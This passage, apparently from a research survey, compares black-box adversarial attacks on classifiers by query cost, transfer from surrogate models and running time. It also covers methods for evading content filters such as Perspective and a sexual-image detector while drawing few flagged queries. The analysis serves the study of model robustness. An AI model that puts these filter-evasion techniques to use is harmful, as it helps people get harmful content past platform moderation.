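The eight cases differ in what the attacker needs and in what counts as success. The table gives one test for each, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Attack and test | Preparation queries | Attack-time queries | Time per example | What the attacker has | Result on unseen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, Inception-v3 | 0 | 11,550 (median) | – | All scores | None; 99.2% on the queried victim |
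| Substitute, Amazon's digit classifier | 800 | 0 | – | Labels, 100 digits | None; 96.2% on the queried victim |
| AdvGAN, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | Not reported | 0 | Under 0.01 ms | Victim's outputs, training pictures | None; 78.5% on the queried victim |
| BIA, 21 ImageNet classifiers | 0 | 0 | – | ImageNet, a public classifier | 42.6% |
| RT-TrPB, PointPillars + V2VNet | 0 | 0 | 54 ms | Shared feature maps, five surrogates | AP falls from 0.91 to 0.61 |
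| VIRTUAL+ with FGSM, ImageNet | 0 | 0 | – | Public classifiers, a stream in random order | 95.0% of 100 chosen images |
| DistFlip+, Perspective | 0 | 0 | About 60 ms | 160,000 labelled comments | 42% |
| IAU-FOA, five closed models | 0 | 0 | – (7,500 gradient computations) | Five public models | 66.7% |

The last column can't be used to rank the attacks. It includes average precision, which isn't a success rate. NES and IAU-FOA had to reach a chosen target, while any wrong label was enough for the substitute, BIA and VIRTUAL+. The perturbation budget was 10/255 for BIA, 16/255 for IAU-FOA and 77/255 for the digits. VIRTUAL+ selected the 100 images it attacked, and random selection would have given a 66% success rate. The DistFlip+ successes include comments whose Perspective label changed only from "toxic" to "uncertain".

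Comparing each fast attack with a slower one on the same victims gives a better idea of how much effectiveness is lost for speed. DistFlip+ and RT-TrPB came close to the slower attacks they replace, but the generator AnyAttack did far worse than M-Attack against the closed models of 2026. Amortisation probably works best when a few kinds of change work repeatedly, such as misspelling an insult, whereas AnyAttack has to imitate a different target each time.

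### When preparation pays

Suppose an attacker spends F queries on preparation and then succeeds on a share s_g of n images. Each success has cost F/(n · s_g) queries. An attacker who instead spends an average of b queries on each image, and succeeds on a share s_q, pays b/s_q per success. The two costs are equal when

n = F · s_q / (b · s_g)

In a test by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries. If preparation took 200,000 queries and the prepared attack succeeded on 80% of images, the break-even point would be

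n = 200,000 · 1 / (2,317 · 0.8) ≈ 108 images

The 200,000 and the 80% are made up for illustration, and b depends heavily on the task. Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, so the 2,317 presumably comes from targeted attacks. At 197 queries per image, the break-even point rises to about 1,270 images.

Some of the earlier results allow the same calculation with measured numbers. Willmott and colleagues used 80,000 queries to build a universal perturbation that fooled ResNet-50 on 71.45% of pictures and VGG-16 on 76.87%. At almost the same perturbation budget, Square Attack averaged 73 queries per picture on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and almost never failed. The universal perturbation would therefore take fewer queries per fooled picture after about 1,500 pictures on ResNet-50 and 3,400 on VGG-16. On handwritten digits, preparation saves queries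 almost immediately, because training the substitute for Amazon's classifier took 800 queries, fewer than NES typically needs for a single digit.

Preparation also makes up for the queries it uses after fewer images when the victim returns less information. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, targeted attacks almost always succeed if the victim returns all its scores, but the best label-only attack succeeds on only 20% of images. Most label-only attempts therefore reach the limit, so each success takes between 40,000 and 50,000 queries, and the hypothetical preparation would make up for its queries after five or six images. In practice, preparing with labels alone would probably take more queries too.

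Many commercial services return a few top scores, rather than all the scores or only a label. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this case by starting from an image of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with NES. With only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better still for most of that range, so it seems nobody yet knows how to make good use of a single score.

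The formula counts all successes equally, but an attacker who needs one particular picture to get through can't make up for a failure by succeeding on another. An attacker who can query the victim can usually keep altering that picture until it works.

**Updates to the victim** can make the preparation useless. The attacker then has to repeat it and alter 108 images before the next update to break even. An attacker with only 50 images to alter in that time would use 200,000 queries for 40 successes, or 5,000 per success, more than twice as many as querying for every image would take. If adapting the old preparation to the new version took only 20,000 queries, the attacker would break even at 11 images after each update.

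How well an attack survives an update to the victim depends on how well it transfers from the old version to the new one. Baluja and Fischer's generator usually failed even on a network that differed from its training victim only in the random starting weights. An operator might therefore defeat a generator fitted to one network by retraining the same design from scratch. An update can do less damage to attacks built on several public surrogates, because they were never fitted to the victim. However, an attacker who sends no queries may not notice that an update has weakened the attack.

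### Trying transfer before querying

An attacker with surrogates can also use them to make fewer queries per image. ODS-RGF, published in 2020, estimates the victim's gradient from queries, as NES does, but takes its test directions from the surrogates' gradients. In the paper that introduced it, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues made adversarial examples on four surrogate models, tried them on the victim, and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed. This succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries. ODS-RGF, given the same four surrogates, averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Square Attack alone averaged 2,317 queries.

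If the images left over for Square Attack were no harder than average, about 95% of images must have transferred at the first attempt. Most of the saving would then come from transfer alone, and only the other 5% would need queries. With b at 117, the hypothetical preparation would break even after about 2,140 images instead of 108. Giving the query-based attacker surrogate models too can therefore change the break-even point between prepared and query-based attacks twentyfold.

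Surrogate gradients can also mislead an attack. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, tested P-RGF, another attack guided by surrogate gradients, on classifiers of handwritten digits. It needed several times as many queries as NES, which used no surrogate. They argue that a gradient describes the surrogate only near one input, and that an attacker should learn which patterns of change work on the surrogate in general.

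Their attack, TREMBA, does this with a generator in two parts. An encoder compresses the picture into a short code z, and a decoder D turns the code into a perturbation

δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

Because tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, δ always stays within the budget ε. Huang and Zhang train the generator to fool a surrogate, without querying the victim. They then attack the victim by running NES on the code instead of the pixels. This search has fewer numbers to adjust, and nearly every code it tries produces the kind of pattern that fooled the surrogate.

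The average numbers of queries for untargeted attacks on three MNIST classifiers, with a budget of 0.2, were:

| Attack | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 4,380 | 5,428 | 1,183 |
| NES, starting from a transferred PGD example | 2,113 | 4,691 | 818 |
| P-RGF | 16,135 | 29,692 | 8,289 |
| TREMBA | 1,064 | 1,359 | 470 |

Starting from a transferred example helped much more on ConvNet1, which had the same design as the surrogate, than on ConvNet2. TREMBA's advantage was large on both.

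These averages include failed attacks, which many papers leave out. If the best attack succeeds on every image and another succeeds on 90%, averaging 1,000 queries when it succeeds, Huang and Zhang count the full limit of 50,000 queries for each of the second attack's failures, which raises its average to 5,900. P-RGF's figures are so high partly because it failed on 60% of the digits for ConvNet2.

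### Generators that learn from each attack

TREMBA keeps its generator fixed while it attacks. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, proposed a generator that adapts to each picture and each victim. They call it MCG, and they train it entirely on a surrogate:

1. Take a batch of 16 pictures. For each one, copy the generator and train the copy for four steps to fool the surrogate on that picture.
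2. Move the shared generator's weights part of the way towards the average of the 16 copies.
3. Repeat with new pictures.

This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly. The aim is a generator that needs only a few training steps to adapt to any new picture.

During the attack, MCG supplies a starting perturbation, and if that fails, an ordinary query-based attack such as Square Attack takes over. Yin and colleagues also use the victim's answers to retrain the last three layers of the surrogate, so that it imitates the victim more closely when they adapt the generator to the next picture. Because the queries made while attacking one picture also help with later ones, the attacker doesn't have to make many queries in advance.

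The table shows the mean number of queries for successful untargeted attacks on ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Every attack succeeded on at least 96.9% of the pictures.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WRN-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 664.5 | 160.2 | 697.6 | 1,232.7 |
| Square Attack | 72.8 | 82.6 | 136.1 | 210.8 |
| Square Attack, starting from MCG | 31.7 | 24.8 | 59.9 | 123.8 |

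MCG reduced Square Attack's mean number of queries by 41% to 70%. On the first three victim models, MCG's first perturbation worked for at least half of the images. For targeted attacks the reduction was only 19% to 32%, which is consistent with the finding that targeted attacks generally transfer poorly.

TREMBA did worse here than Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, although Yin and colleagues compare TREMBA only with MCG combined with another method, CG-Attack. TREMBA's targeted attacks succeeded on 13.3% of images against Inception-v3. The test may put TREMBA at a disadvantage, because it used a single surrogate and Huang and Zhang had trained their ImageNet generator on four. Still, an attack that uses surrogates should at least beat a good one that doesn't.

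MCG also shows how much a small number of queries can add to transfer. Without feedback from the victim, its best version succeeded on 50.7% to 80.0% of pictures across the four victims. When Square Attack continued the search, it succeeded on every picture, using the 25 to 124 queries listed in the table.

MCG reduced queries by less when the surrogate was a poor guide to the victim. With a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 and victims trained on CIFAR-100, which share no labels, it still cut Square Attack's queries by 38% to 57%. Against two adversarially trained ImageNet models, it cut them by only 8% and 17%.

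Yin and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that labels photographs. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 100 pictures, with at most 500 queries per picture. MCG raised Square Attack's success rate from 49% to 69% and lowered its mean query count nearly fourfold, from 50.8 to 13.7. Those means leave out failed attempts. If every failed attempt used all 500 queries, the total number of queries per success fell from about 570 to 240, a little more than twofold.

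### Saving queries by spending computing time

Adapting a generator to every picture gives up the speed that made generators attractive. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, measured the running time of several hybrid attacks on a recent data-centre graphics card, an Nvidia B200:

| Attack | Training beforehand | Time per picture |
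|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 11 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| DifAttack | 1.4 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| CG-Attack | 4.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| MCG with CG-Attack | 19 hours | 18 minutes |

An AdvGAN generator would have altered more than 100 million small images in those 18 minutes. These attacks make sense for an attacker who has plenty of computing power but can send the victim only a few queries.

The attacks also did much worse on newer victims. With at most 100 queries per picture, MCG succeeded on 82.6% of pictures against ResNet-50, averaging four queries per success. Against five more recent designs, only one of which was a convolutional network, its success rate ranged from 20.9% to 49.4%. Yin and colleagues had used ResNet-50 as their ImageNet surrogate. If Song and colleagues kept it, the first victim was practically a copy of the surrogate, and the results on the other five better show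 what the attack can do.

A picture fitted to one victim's answers may not fool other models. The pictures MCG altered to fool Swin, a transformer, also fooled ResNet-50 in 37.7% of cases, but two other transformers in only 9.8% and 6.5%. An attacker who wants to reuse altered pictures on several victims may do better with an attack designed for transfer.

Song and colleagues propose ASA, an attack with no perturbation budget. A language model suggests changes to the background, weather or materials in a photograph, and an image editor makes them. ASA then uses the victim's scores to choose which changes to keep and combine. It succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs across eight victims, averaging 6 to 14 queries per success and 26 seconds per photograph. The editor and language model are already trained, so ASA needs no training of its own.

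Those rates aren't comparable with MCG's, since anyone can see that a photograph now shows fog. In a second test, Song and colleagues took the editing instructions that had worked against Swin and applied them unchanged to 21,500 new pictures of the same classes. On average, 11 classifiers misclassified 43% of the results, compared with 31% when the instructions came from a version of ASA without its guided search. Much of ASA's success may therefore come from the general difficulty of edited scenes, and the classifiers would probably make some of these errors without any edit. Reusing an instruction requires no further queries, so it works somewhat like a universal perturbation for one class of objects.

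Transfer attacks, which never query the victim, can rank differently when given equal time instead of equal steps. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps, but Suya and colleagues let 11 attacks run for 30 minutes on each batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 targeted steps against DenseNet-201, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same time. Its success rate rose from less than 20% after the usual 40 steps to nearly 80%.

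The attacker still has to decide when to stop. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, long before success on the victim levelled off, so an attacker who stopped there would lose most of the benefit. The surrogates' loss didn't show when to stop either. In the targeted test, it kept improving after success on the victim had stalled. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, but the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end. More steps help against some victims and harm the attack against others, and an attacker who never queries the victim can't tell which will happen.

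The ranking of query-based attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by number of queries or by running time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, one using Bayesian optimisation and the other a much simpler search called RayS. Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often with few queries, but it is slow to compute each query, and RayS succeeded far more often in the same running time. When the victim returned all its scores, Square Attack beat Bayesian optimisation on both measures.

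### Queries that raise an alarm

All these comparisons count every query as equal. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is wrong for the systems that people have most reason to attack. A social network's filter looks for forbidden pictures. Uploading a harmless photograph costs the user almost nothing, but a picture that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

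cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a query that the filter labels as bad. Unlike stateful detection, this penalty doesn't require the operator to compare queries with one another.

On ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues treated each picture's original label as bad and counted how often label-only attacks on ResNet-50 received that label. The first four attacks limit the overall length of the perturbation to 10, and the last two limit the change to each value to 8/255. The figures are medians.

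| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| RayS, limit per value | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump, limit per value | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. Label-only attacks search near the decision boundary, where about half of the points are on the side that gets flagged. Untargeted attacks that use scores, such as Square Attack, would have an even larger share of their queries flagged. They start from the bad picture and stop at the first success, so every query except the last is flagged.

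Some of this waste is avoidable. Many label-only attacks repeatedly use binary search to measure how far the boundary lies in a given direction, halving the interval with each query. With 1,000 possible positions, that takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The attacker could instead start at the far end, where the picture is altered so much that the filter accepts it, and move towards the original one position at a time. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Allowing two flagged queries reduces the maximum to 45, because the attacker can take large steps until the first flag and small ones after it. This is the same problem as the egg-drop puzzle, which asks how to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.

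Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to modify several attacks so that fewer of their queries would be flagged. Their version of RayS had 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original but sent 2.1 to 3.4 times as many harmless ones. The total hardly changes because most of the original's queries were flagged. The modified RayS also evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

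HopSkipJump uses more than 90% of its queries to test whether single points are on the right side of the boundary, and the trick doesn't help with those. The version designed to draw fewer flags cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and sent 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one, which may be realistic if flags lead to a banned account.

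The break-even point also shifts in favour of preparation when flagged queries matter more than unflagged ones, because an attacker training a surrogate can choose its inputs, and many of them can be harmless. If one preparation query in ten is flagged, nearly every query of the competing attack is flagged, and only flags matter, the break-even point in the earlier example falls from 108 images to about 11. The one-in-ten share is again invented, and a surrogate trained on few flagged inputs may approximate the filter's boundary poorly.

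A zero-query attack can raise an alarm only when it submits the finished input. DistFlip+ succeeds on 42% of comments against Perspective, so if every failure were flagged, an attacker would collect about 1.4 flags per success, compared with RayS's 244 for one picture. Choosing the inputs well reduces the number further. If 95% of the chosen inputs get through, as with VIRTUAL+ on ImageNet, the attacker collects one flag for every 19 successes.
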